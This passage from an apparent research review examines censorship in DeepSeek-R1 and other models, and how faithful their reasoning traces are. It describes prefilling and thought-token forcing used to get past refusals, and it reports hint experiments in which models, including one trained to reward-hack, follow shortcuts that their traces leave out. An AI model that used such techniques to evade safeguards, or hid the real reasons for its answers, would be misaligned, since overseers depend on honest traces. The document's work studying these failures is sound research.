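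With all else held fixed, an empty trace raised the refusal rate from 0% to 3%. This effect is very small next to the strong correlation in the table, which suggests that refusals depend mostly on the subject of the question. The experiment has two limits. First, the model picked its most probable token at every step, so the experiment would miss any shift towards refusal too small to make refusal the most likely reply. Second, the questions were all harmless. The missing reasoning could matter more on a question about Tiananmen Square, which the model is already likely to refuse. Supplying the first words of a trace often gets the model to answer such questions, and the method for finding its forbidden topics relies on this. But supplying them adds words as well as reasoning, so it tests something slightly different.

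To look for a weaker influence, Rager and colleagues turned to the model's logits, the raw scores that a network gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Immediately after the end of the trace, they compared the score of "Sorry", which stands for a refusal, with the score of "Okay", which they used as a reference:

d = logit(Sorry) − logit(Okay)

S = d with an empty trace ÷ d with the model's normal trace

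For the 100 harmless questions, they obtained S = 3.43 ± 1.21. They take any value above 1 to mean that an empty trace makes refusal more likely, and conclude that thought suppression causally influences refusal even for harmless questions. A few paragraphs earlier, they describe its causal impact as limited.

This reading of S holds only if the denominator is positive. Raising e to the power of the difference d gives the probability of "Sorry" divided by the probability of "Okay". If d is +2 with the normal trace and +6.86 with an empty one, "Sorry" goes from about 7 times as likely as "Okay" to about 950 times as likely. The model has moved towards refusing, and S is 3.43. S is also 3.43 if d is −2 with the normal trace and −6.86 with an empty one, but "Sorry" then goes from about a seventh as likely as "Okay" to about a thousandth as likely, so the model has moved away from refusing. If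 d went from −2 to +1, the model would have clearly moved towards refusing, but S would be −0.5.

The paper gives the ratio but not the two differences or their signs. Since the model answers these 100 questions normally, one might expect "Sorry" to score below "Okay", making the denominator negative. The result would then point the opposite way from the conclusion. This is far from certain, because few ordinary answers begin with either word. A smaller concern is the choice of words. The researchers describe "Sorry" as a common first token in the model's refusals, but some of the refusals they quote begin "I am sorry", which the score for "Sorry" misses. They avoided the longer phrase because "I am" is common in many kinds of text.

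Subtracting d with the normal trace from d with an empty trace would have been better than dividing. The difference is positive whenever the odds of "Sorry" against "Okay" have risen, whatever the signs of the two values, and unlike a ratio, it doesn't become extremely large because a denominator is close to zero. Until someone reports that difference, the 3 refusals in 100 are better evidence on whether an empty trace causes refusal.

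### Traces that contain more than the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found almost the reverse pattern. In February and March 2025, they tested the full R1 through DeepSeek's API on 646 topics from the same archive of deleted Chinese articles that Naseh and colleagues used. Each prompt asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on a social issue in China and then named the topic. Another 20 prompts, on subjects such as the Suez Canal blockage and global warming, served as a baseline.

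Twelve of the 646 prompts produced neither a trace nor an answer. Four of them returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank, which looks like blocking by the service. For every other prompt, the trace contained at least one keyword from the topic. The researchers then checked whether the keywords survived into the answer, using a relevance score:

relevance = (topic keywords in the answer ÷ topic keywords in the trace) × 100

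The score was zero in 72 cases (11%), meaning the trace discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Many of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Answers omitted keywords more often for topics about particular events than for topics about general issues.

None of the baseline answers scored zero, but there were only 20 of them, so this isn't strong evidence by itself. If the true rate were 11% for every kind of topic, a set of 20 answers would still contain no zeros about one time in ten. Median scores were also lower for sensitive topics than for the baseline, a statistically significant difference. A keyword count can be wrong in both directions, since an answer can discuss a protest without naming it, or name it and then repeat the official account.

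To find what R1's answers had reworded, Qiu and colleagues also gave each trace to the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with these "expected" answers, R1's actual answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective". They made more use of "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

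This comparison is much weaker than the keyword count. It assumes that R1 hands its trace to a separate model that writes the answer, but a single network writes both. V3 also has its own restrictions, and gave formulaic pro-China replies to 12.9% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. Some of the words that went missing most often, such as "comment", "dimension" and "objective", may only be planning vocabulary. If a trace plans an objective comment covering several dimensions, V3 would tend to repeat those words, even though a finished answer doesn't need them.

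The 72 dropped topics still matter for anyone relying on traces. With thought suppression, the reader sees only a formulaic answer and has no reasoning to compare it with. In the cases that Qiu and colleagues describe, the trace is more informative than the answer, and the mismatch between them is a sign that something interfered. The mismatch doesn't show what interfered. The team used DeepSeek's own API, so either the model changed the subject or other software replaced its answer.

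### Why the same model shows both patterns

Qiu and colleagues found far less outright censorship than *R1dacted*, and suggested that this was because the earlier audit had used distilled models with stricter moderation. That explanation can't be right, because Naseh and colleagues got their high rates from the full R1, and the distilled models hardly censored anything. Language doesn't explain the difference either. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts into Chinese, 99.6% still drew a censored reply, nearly always with an empty trace, whereas all but 12 of Qiu and colleagues' Chinese prompts produced traces with relevant content.

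Two explanations remain. One is the wording, since a request to comment on an issue is less direct than a factual question, and R1 is sensitive to the kind of task it gets. The other is again the layout of the prompt. If DeepSeek's API follows the company's own advice and starts the trace for the model, R1 has to write something before it answers. A restriction that would otherwise have produced an empty trace could then take effect later, when R1 moves from the trace to the answer. Both patterns would then have the same cause, and the layout would determine whether it shows up in the trace or in the answer. Anyone with the hardware to run the full weights could test this by giving R1 the 646 topics both with and without the extra line break.

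A third pattern appears in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, each in Chinese and English. R1 scored zero in both languages. Its traces, like its answers, repeated the official position, and they included the sentence "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". The paper treats this as a more sophisticated form of ideological embedding, and it may be for someone who wants accurate information about Taiwan. But this trace is the most useful of the three for understanding why the model answered as it did, because it contains a rule that the model appears to be following. Nobody removed the rule to see whether the answer changed, so its influence is likely but unproven.

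The traces of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B were even more open when it refused, though Naseh and colleagues counted only 13 clear refusals in their 10,030 prompts. In the one they print, the trace covers the events of 1989 in order, including the martial law declaration and the killings. It then includes a note that the model can't discuss politically sensitive topics and a plan for declining politely. The answer shown to the user contains the refusal and none of the history.

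### Newer Chinese models

Political restrictions persist in 2026 models, though unevenly. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests to write political claims, comparing claims critical of China with harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. The gap was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi could respond, which accounts for part of Kimi's gap. For ten of the 19 models, compliance dropped by less than 10 points. The benchmark scores only answers, so it can't show whether these models skip their reasoning as R1 did.

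The most detailed recent audit is by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They wrote 90 questions on 12 censored subjects and scored the answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, against facts taken from an uncensored model. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax-M2.5 and an updated R1 (R1-0528) all averaged below 30. The researchers had picked the questions that an older Qwen model answered worst, which favoured low scores. They left out the 70B distilled model that Rager and colleagues had audited, after finding in early trials that it stated falsehoods much less often than the full R1. They suspect the difference arises because the distilled model is built on a Llama model, which has no such censorship.

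Their audit does not count empty traces, but it found that switching reasoning on made no significant difference to honesty in the Qwen3 models. A written trace therefore doesn't guarantee a more truthful answer, even though a missing one often goes with censorship in R1. When the researchers closed the trace at the start for one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, it still wrote out its reasoning, so forcing an empty trace does not work on every model.

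The other observation is that R1-0528 answered a sensitive question much more honestly when the researchers put 16 unrelated factual questions, with truthful answers, ahead of it. Its traces often included the observation that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, apparently as a reason to answer. The researchers had added those questions and measured their effect, so in this case the traces included something that had changed the answer.

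## The list of forbidden topics drawn out of DeepSeek-R1

If an open-weight model leaves its reasoning trace empty, anyone running it can write the beginning of the trace and let the model continue. Rager and Bau did this with R1 in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released it, and got a numbered list of things the model should not mention (*Auditing AI Bias*, 2025). Later writers have tended to treat the list as an admission. For example, *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their hidden objectives, describes the technique as making R1 "admit" the topics it is trained not to discuss. If the list is an admission, it contains reasons for R1's refusals that its ordinary traces leave out.

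### Writing the first words of the trace

Rager and Bau call their method thought-token forcing. They adapted it from prefilling attacks, in which someone writes the opening of a model's answer to get around a refusal. A language model continues whatever text it has, and nothing in the trace marks which words a researcher put there.

They first used it to recover facts. When they asked what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests, R1 apologised and suggested talking about mathematics, coding and logic instead. But when they opened the trace with "I know this", R1 described student-led protests, martial law, a death toll estimated in the thousands, and the censorship that followed.

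To get the list, they kept the question and changed the opening. The new opening was a reminder, in the model's own voice, that its fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a model to its job) required it to avoid sensitive topics, and that every answer had to leave out the following points. It ended with the number 1, and R1 filled in seven points: the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong, Tibet independence, Uighur separatists, Taiwan independence, Hong Kong independence and Xinjiang independence.

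When the question and opening were in Chinese, R1 wrote five much broader rules. They excluded any misconduct by the Chinese government or the Communist Party, and any government misconduct involving policies or laws, historical events, or cultural or social issues.

Rager and Bau's question had already named only one of the seven English topics, the Tiananmen protests, although they stress that they had not suggested any. The opening also supplied the ideas that a list existed, that it came from fine-tuning and that it applied to every answer. They called the lists "highly suggestive" but cautioned that they "do not yet fully understand the causal connection" between the lists and the model's behaviour. Later citations mostly repeat the list without this caveat.

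### From one list to a search

A single list can be incomplete, and it can include topics that the model discusses readily. Rager and Bau, with two colleagues, later defined refusal discovery, the task of finding all the topics a model refuses to discuss without knowing them in advance. Their program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, works like a web crawler that follows links from page to page.

The crawler starts by asking the model about the phrase "a sensitive topic". It begins the model's output with text that calls for a list and keeps the first ten items the model writes. It then translates any Chinese into English and discards items too similar in meaning to those it already has. For each new item, it has the model write six requests for help, then submits them. An item counts as refused if the model declines at least three of the six, either by refusing to write the request or by refusing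 to carry it out. Refused items become the starting points for further rounds, and another language model sorts the results into topics.

Six requests make for a rough test. If the model refuses requests about an item with probability p, and the six outcomes are independent, then:

P(item counts as refused) = Σ C(6, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 3 … 6

A topic the model refuses 10% of the time has a 1.6% chance of counting as refused. At a refusal rate of 25% the chance is 17%, and at 80% it is 98%. A long crawl will therefore pick up a few topics the model usually discusses.

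The separate test is still the crawler's main improvement on the January list. Rager and colleagues warn that a planted opening can carry the evaluator's bias into what the model writes, so they check each item without one. An item's place in the final results therefore depends on how the model responds to ordinary requests, whatever led the model to write it. The test misses censorship that doesn't take the form of a refusal, such as R1's formulaic praise for China, which a program that looks for refusals may count as compliance.

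Rager and colleagues tested how much the crawler finds by running it on Tulu-3-8B, a small model with public safety-training data. The data cover 36 topics, in ten categories, that the model should refuse. The crawler found 30 of them (83%), while simply asking the model what it refuses found 28 (77%) with fewer prompts. The abstract gives the crawler's count as 31, but the table in the paper adds up to 30, which matches both the 83% and the six topics listed as missed. Tulu-3 is not a reasoning model, so the planted words went at the start of its answer, and the test provides little evidence about forcing a trace.

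The crawler did much better than direct questioning on the distilled 70B version of R1. Repeatedly asking the model which topics it refused produced the usual harmful ones but not those sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The crawler found refusals on topics including Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and censorship itself. The raw results are messy and include false advertising for medicines, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and a stock apology that the crawler had wrongly recorded as a topic.

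Rager and colleagues list further limits on their project page. The crawler can find only topics that a model can name, and a model might systematically refuse some that it can't. The crawler also requires an interface that lets the auditor write the start of a response, which OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer at the time. It cannot show whether the developer intended a refusal or the model learned it by accident from its training data.

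### Perplexity's "uncensored" R1

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages. It checked the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and language models as judges, according to its model card, *R1 1776*.

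Rager and colleagues crawled the 70B version in two forms, one with the original 16-bit weights and one quantized, with each weight rounded to 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit version refused none of the ten. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version reasoned about the question and described the protests and the crackdown. The 8-bit version produced an empty trace and a statement that it could not answer.

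This affected paying customers, because Perplexity's own API showed similar censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version but deployed the 8-bit one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding could have this effect if the retraining changed many weights only slightly. A change smaller than the gap between two 8-bit values can disappear when the software rounds the weight, and losing many such changes would partly restore the model's earlier behaviour. Nobody has shown that this happened here. If it did, Perplexity's retraining had suppressed R1's tendency to refuse without removing it.

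A fixed test with a question about Tiananmen Square would also have caught the problem if Perplexity had run it on the version it deployed, though Rager and colleagues present the case as a success for open-ended search over fixed tests. To test whether the list reflects actual refusals, an auditor could plant the same opening in both versions and compare the lists before checking for refusals. If the 16-bit version still lists Tiananmen and Taiwan but answers questions about them freely, a model can produce such a list without refusing to discuss the topics on it.

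### Four readings of the list

There are four possible explanations for the January list, and they lead to different predictions. Training might have given R1 a rule that it consults before answering. R1 might instead have learned a tendency to refuse, with no rule behind it, and be describing that tendency correctly. It might be guessing from the large amount of published text about what Chinese censors forbid. Or the planted words might have produced the list, because text that announces numbered prohibitions has to go on to list some.

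| Reading | English and Chinese lists | Other models given the same opening | Match with actual refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | Same content in both | No such list without the same training | Close, and altering the rule alters the refusals |
| Self-description | Differ only where the refusals differ | Each lists its own refusals | Closer than an outsider's guess |
| General knowledge | Each follows what people write in that language | Similar list from any well-informed model that takes itself to be Chinese | As good as public knowledge |
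| Planted words | Each follows the wording of its opening | A list of some kind from almost any model | No particular match |

The readings can also combine. The opening could determine that R1 writes a list of prohibitions while something else determines what goes on it.

### Differences between languages

The English and Chinese lists share little wording, which is evidence against R1 reciting a single stored text. Both lists could still reflect a looser kind of rule, because several of the English topics are examples of what the Chinese rules would exclude.

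The difference also makes it harder to read the model's output as an accurate description of its own behaviour. The full R1 censored nearly all of the *R1dacted* prompts in both Chinese and English, so an accurate description should not have changed much with the language. Rager and Bau do not give the size of the model they ran, so this comparison may involve two different models.

General knowledge explains the difference more easily. English-language writing about Chinese censorship tends to name particular taboos, while Chinese regulations use broad categories. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) quote China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which prohibit "harming the nation's image" and undermining "national unity and social stability". The crawl of the 70B model produced very similar phrases in Chinese, including anything that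 could damage the nation's image and interests. But the model could have picked up such phrases either from ordinary web pages or from training that DeepSeek designed to comply with the rules.

Models without Chinese censorship training also respond differently in the two languages. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's position when they answered in Chinese. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models and found generally more refusals in Chinese. The difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and the rest. In Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the questions, while the models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. A difference between languages is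 therefore weak evidence for a special rule in R1.

### The same kind of opening in other models

Rager and colleagues ran the crawler with the same settings on Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison is especially useful because DeepSeek built the 70B distilled model from that Llama model, so the two should share most of their general knowledge. Llama's results included hacking, invasion of privacy, sexual content involving minors and politics in general, but no specifically Chinese subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused none of the Chinese subjects either.

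A planted opening is therefore not enough to produce a list of Chinese taboos. But the comparison is imperfect, because the crawler keeps only the items that a model refuses. Llama could have proposed Taiwan and then answered every question about it. The one raw Llama list that the researchers print contains items such as manipulation, graphic violence and self-harm, which suggests that Llama did not propose Taiwan, but a single list is weak evidence. Training on R1's outputs may also have taught the distilled model to present itself as a Chinese product, and it could then infer what such a product should avoid.

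The opening of the trace strongly affects the kind of list a model writes. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) tried a variation on Alibaba's Qwen3. It asked about China's international reputation and began the trace with a reminder of the instructions Qwen3 was given in fine-tuning for every answer about China. Qwen3's list included "Keep the answer positive and constructive" and an instruction to focus on China's achievements. The list stayed the same over several runs. When the researcher replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the model wrote instructions to be neutral and objective.

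The contrast between countries shows that the planted words alone do not determine the content. Qwen3 evidently associates China with a different manner of answering, and its ordinary answer to the question was entirely positive too. But the list for China also included an instruction to answer in English. No developer would train a model to answer every question about China in English, so Qwen3 must have made up at least that item to suit the question. China Media Project goes too far in describing the list as the instructions the model "applied to itself", because the researcher told the model that it had instructions and asked for them.

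The best evidence that R1 could have guessed the list comes from Casademunt and colleagues. They dropped the usual chat layout and gave R1-0528 the start of a document about a "censored Chinese AI system" and the answers it gives. R1 often continued with further examples. When one document began with a question about Falun Gong, R1 added invented exchanges on Taiwan, the Hong Kong protests, the Uyghurs, Tiananmen Square, Xi Jinping, the origin of Covid-19 and the social credit system, each with a censored reply and an honest one. R1 can therefore name most of the subjects on the January list when writing about another AI, without needing to consult a rule or describe itself.

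The same researchers found that two other Chinese model families, GLM and MiMo, answered the sensitive questions they were asked fairly honestly. These models would make a good control for the January experiment. If GLM listed the same seven topics after the same opening and then answered questions about them, general knowledge would be enough to explain the list.

### How well the list matches the refusals

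R1 does censor the topics on the January list, but the list is far from complete. It covers only a few of the 96 sensitive categories in *R1dacted* and none of the harmful requests that R1 also refuses. The crawler, which started from a neutral phrase, found both political and harmful topics in the distilled model. The question about Tiananmen Square had probably steered R1 towards politics, so the list reflects that context more than the full range of R1's restrictions.

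A good match would not settle much, because a stored rule, an accurate self-description and an informed guess would all produce one. Cases where a model's behaviour differs from what an outsider would expect are more revealing, and Tulu-3 offers a few. The crawler and plain asking both found all 16 of its topics in the categories for hate speech, violence, fraud, privacy and other harms, which almost anyone could guess. Both methods missed six topics, four of which were requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to express curiosity or share a challenge. One would expect this pattern if Tulu-3 were describing a typical AI assistant rather than itself, but the missed topics may also be harder to put into words.

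### Whether models can describe their own training

It is plausible that models can describe their own behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, found that fine-tuned models could describe behaviours they had learned from examples, without being trained to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments. They trained models to choose risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to manoeuvre another player into saying a secret word. Then they asked simple questions, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety.

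After a very small change to one layer of the network, the model described itself correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. In the word game, the figures were 66% and 56% for two different secret words. Adding a single steering vector (a fixed direction in the model's activations) had nearly the same effect. The vectors for risk and code were almost unrelated, and a vector from one task did little to improve self-description in the other.

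This suggests how a model could describe itself correctly without examining itself. A vector that pushes the model towards risk could make it both choose the gamble and say "risk" when asked, so the description would be true because it has the same cause as the choice. R1's training could likewise have made it avoid Taiwan as a subject and also made it likely to include Taiwan in any list of things to avoid.

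Gondil (2026) also tested self-prediction in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asking four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sending the same requests in fresh conversations. The models were right between 80.0% and 95.7% of the time. They were much less accurate on requests they refused only some of the time. The requests concerned weapons, drugs, fraud and similar harms, not politics. Gondil compared each model's predictions only with its own behaviour, so a model with a good general sense of what AI assistants refuse would also have scored well.

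A stricter test is whether a model can report facts about itself that other models can't work out. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that it can. Models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions after the researchers changed the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), however, argues that models' self-reports are generic. When training improves a model's self-reports, the paper subtracts the change in a cross-model average and counts only the remainder as self-specific. It also notes that such training changes the behaviour the model has to predict.

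No comparable control exists for R1's list. A researcher could ask several models from outside China to guess which topics R1 refuses, then score their lists and R1's against R1's actual refusals. If R1's list were no more accurate than the others, there would be little reason to think it drew on information that only R1 has.

### Recovering facts and recovering reasons

A planted opening is a good way to get checkable facts out of a model that withholds them. Earlier work used artificial cases. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three families of models to keep secrets, so the researchers knew what there was to find. Casademunt and colleagues proposed censored Chinese models as a more natural test, because developers had trained these models to withhold information for reasons unrelated to research. The team counted how many of more than 1,500 known facts each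 method recovered.

Writing the start of the answer for the Qwen3 models made them give more true facts, although one of the two also made more false statements. Training on general examples of honesty had the largest effect on the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten attempts at each question, it revealed 26% of the facts before the training and 73% after. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must have known the facts already.

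These results support the "I know this" experiment, in which R1 produced history that anyone can look up, much more than they support the list, which consists of claims about R1 itself. Planted openings have done less well when researchers knew what a model was hiding about its aims. *Spilling the Beans* notes that in earlier work these openings recovered only partial hints of a hidden objective.

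Casademunt and colleagues also compared two ways of asking a model whether one of its answers was false. When they presented the answer as another model's work, the censored models judged it almost as well as an uncensored model. When they asked for a confession instead, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Its statements about its own honesty were therefore misleading, even though it could distinguish true from false answers on the censored subjects. R1 is a different model, but it too could have detailed information about Chinese censorship and still report its own inaccurately.

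### What the list implies about R1's reasons

The planted words clearly gave the list its form and its stated origin in fine-tuning, but they do not explain why R1 listed Chinese political topics when Llama did not. R1 is probably not reciting a fixed text, because the list changed so much with the language. The content probably came from general knowledge, a learned tendency to avoid these subjects, or both, and the existing experiments cannot separate the two.

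If R1 uses a stored rule, its ordinary traces leave out one of the most important influences on its answers, and the planted opening revealed it. Those traces are often empty on these subjects, so the rule would have to work entirely within the network's activations. To show that the rule affects the answers, a researcher would have to find it there and remove it.

If the list is a correct self-description, users can learn from it what R1 will refuse, but the reason for any particular refusal would still be missing from the trace. Similarly, a person who says "I avoid lifts" may be right about the habit without knowing how it started.

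If R1 was guessing, the list is not evidence about its reasons, even if every item is correct. An outside expert on Chinese censorship could have listed the same seven topics without knowing what happened inside R1. R1's stated reasons would be just as far from the reasons that shaped its answers as before, but the difference would be harder to notice because the trace would now contain a convincing explanation.

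If the planted words largely produced the list, it mainly reflects the researchers' assumption that R1 had prohibitions to report. They could measure how much a written list affects R1's answers by adding a harmless topic, such as types of tea, and then asking about tea. A refusal would show that R1 obeys a list once it is in the trace, but not that R1 follows one when the trace is empty.

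## Planted hints: experiments on whether traces mention what changed the answer

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows exactly why R1 refuses a question about Taiwan, so an auditor has nothing to check the model's stated reasons against. In a hint test, researchers supply the reason themselves. They add a clue to a question, confirm that it changes the answer, and then check whether the trace mentions it. The professor in the chemistry example is one of the standard clues.

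*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) reports results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eleven chose a wrong answer more often when a simple hint pointed to it, often without mentioning the hint. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint, while for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b the difference was 3 points. When the models had to do some calculation to read the hint, the rate of following it without mentioning it fell almost to the no-hint level for most of them.

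### How the test works

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were not reasoning models but wrote out steps when asked. In one version, the researchers reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). When such patterns pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The written steps often argued for the wrong answers and systematically failed to mention the pattern.

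Later researchers turned this into a score. They ask each question with and without the hint, and keep only the cases where the answer switched to the hinted option:

score = traces that admit using the hint ÷ answers that switched to the hinted option

If 200 answers switch and 50 of the traces mention using the hint, the score is 25%. Some of the 200 would have switched without the hint, because answers vary from run to run. The hint did not cause those switches, so counting them makes the model look less faithful than it is. If 40 of the switches were due to chance, excluding them raises the score to 50 out of 160, or 31%.

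Models sometimes switch answers by chance, and it is hard to know how many of these switches to subtract. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation group METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 graduate-level science questions twice, with no hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, then answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the right answer, the model would have appeared to follow it without saying so in all 16 cases. Anthropic later added a correction that assumes a guess is equally likely to land on any option. METR objects that a model often rules out one or two options first and guesses among the rest.

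The score also leaves out answers that didn't switch, even if the hint affected them. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured such effects by running three small open-weight models hundreds of times on each question. They tracked the log-odds of the hinted answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. On average, a hint from a given source raised the log-odds by about the same amount for any starting p between 10% and 90%.

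In the chemistry example, the professor's hint raises the chance of C from 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 16. The same change in odds would raise an option from 70% to 97%. The model would usually have chosen that option without the hint, so the hint test would seldom count the question, even though the hint is still an operative factor.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known hint test comes from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, who published it in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six types of hint:

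- an expert's opinion
- an answer the model had supposedly given before
- a visual pattern marking one option
- an answer hidden in the question's metadata
- grading code that revealed the expected answer
- a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer

Some hints were correct and others were deliberately wrong. Averaged across all hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 did so in 39%.

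Claude mentioned the more troubling hints, such as the unauthorised access, 41% of the time, and R1 mentioned them 19% of the time. Anthropic treats both rates as low, though Claude's was above its average for hints in general and R1's was below.

Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short traces doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 still represented their reasoning more faithfully than the ordinary models that preceded them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

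Anthropic then tried to raise the score through training. The researchers reasoned that a model that relies more on its trace to solve hard problems might also put more of its real reasons there. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, using outcome-based reinforcement learning. At first, the score rose by 63% relative to its starting value on hint-test questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 41% on those from GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. The scores then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training did not improve them.

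In the last experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for following wrong hints. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. The model learned to take the hinted answer on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the training environments its traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic illustrates this with a medical question that asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer and includes a hint pointing to fish. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

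Chance switching can't explain that result, because the model followed the hint almost every time. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so the model gained nothing by mentioning the hint. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely almost completely on a shortcut while still giving ordinary reasons in its trace. But the shortcut was very easy to use, which mattered a great deal.

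### Later models and the choice of judge

In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, tested a larger set of open-weight reasoning models, 12 in all, on 498 questions. He used versions of Anthropic's six hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the hint types led models to switch answers 10,276 times, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, acknowledged the hint in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases.

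R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge may have counted a broader range of statements as admissions.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), examined the judge's influence by scoring the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone, judging every trace, gave 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods for each type of hint.

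| Hint | Switched answers | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Expected answer in the grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods disagreed most about the expert. In 883 cases, the search and panel found an acknowledgement of the expert, but Sonnet judged that the answer did not depend on it. The reverse happened in only 2 cases. For example, a trace might begin "The professor thinks it is C, but let me check", and then give bond energies as the reason for choosing C.

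The looser count suits a monitor meant only to detect attempts to influence the model. The stricter count is closer to measuring faithfulness. The model switched its answer when the hint appeared, so a trace that explains the switch entirely by the chemistry probably misstates the reason. Neither count was checked against human labels. The choice of count also changes how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

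Small changes to the hint also affect faithfulness scores. In one evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had reported scores of 60% when the hint was an expert's opinion and 0% when it was leaked grading code. METR varied the presentation of the hints and found that the scores were sensitive to such details. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

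In the comparison by Dhoot and colleagues, some of GPT-5.5's apparent concealment may come from the summariser, because the model's raw traces are hidden. The two models with the smallest effect, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron3-120b, both have open weights. The study used only 60 questions per model, so small differences between models are uncertain.

When a company hides the trace, users may learn much less about what shaped the answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, they appeared in 93.0% of traces and no answers. Young calls this suppression, which goes too far, because a multiple-choice answer can be very short and need not repeat the reasoning.

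### Why a trace might leave out the hint

One explanation is that mentioning the hint doesn't help the model reach the answer. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that statements in a trace generally serve that purpose. An intermediate result is worth writing down because the model can use it later, but a sentence about the professor's influence may have no such use. A model can therefore leave it out even if it has no tendency to conceal things. On this view the hint still nudges the reasoning, for instance by making the model more willing to accept a weak argument for C.

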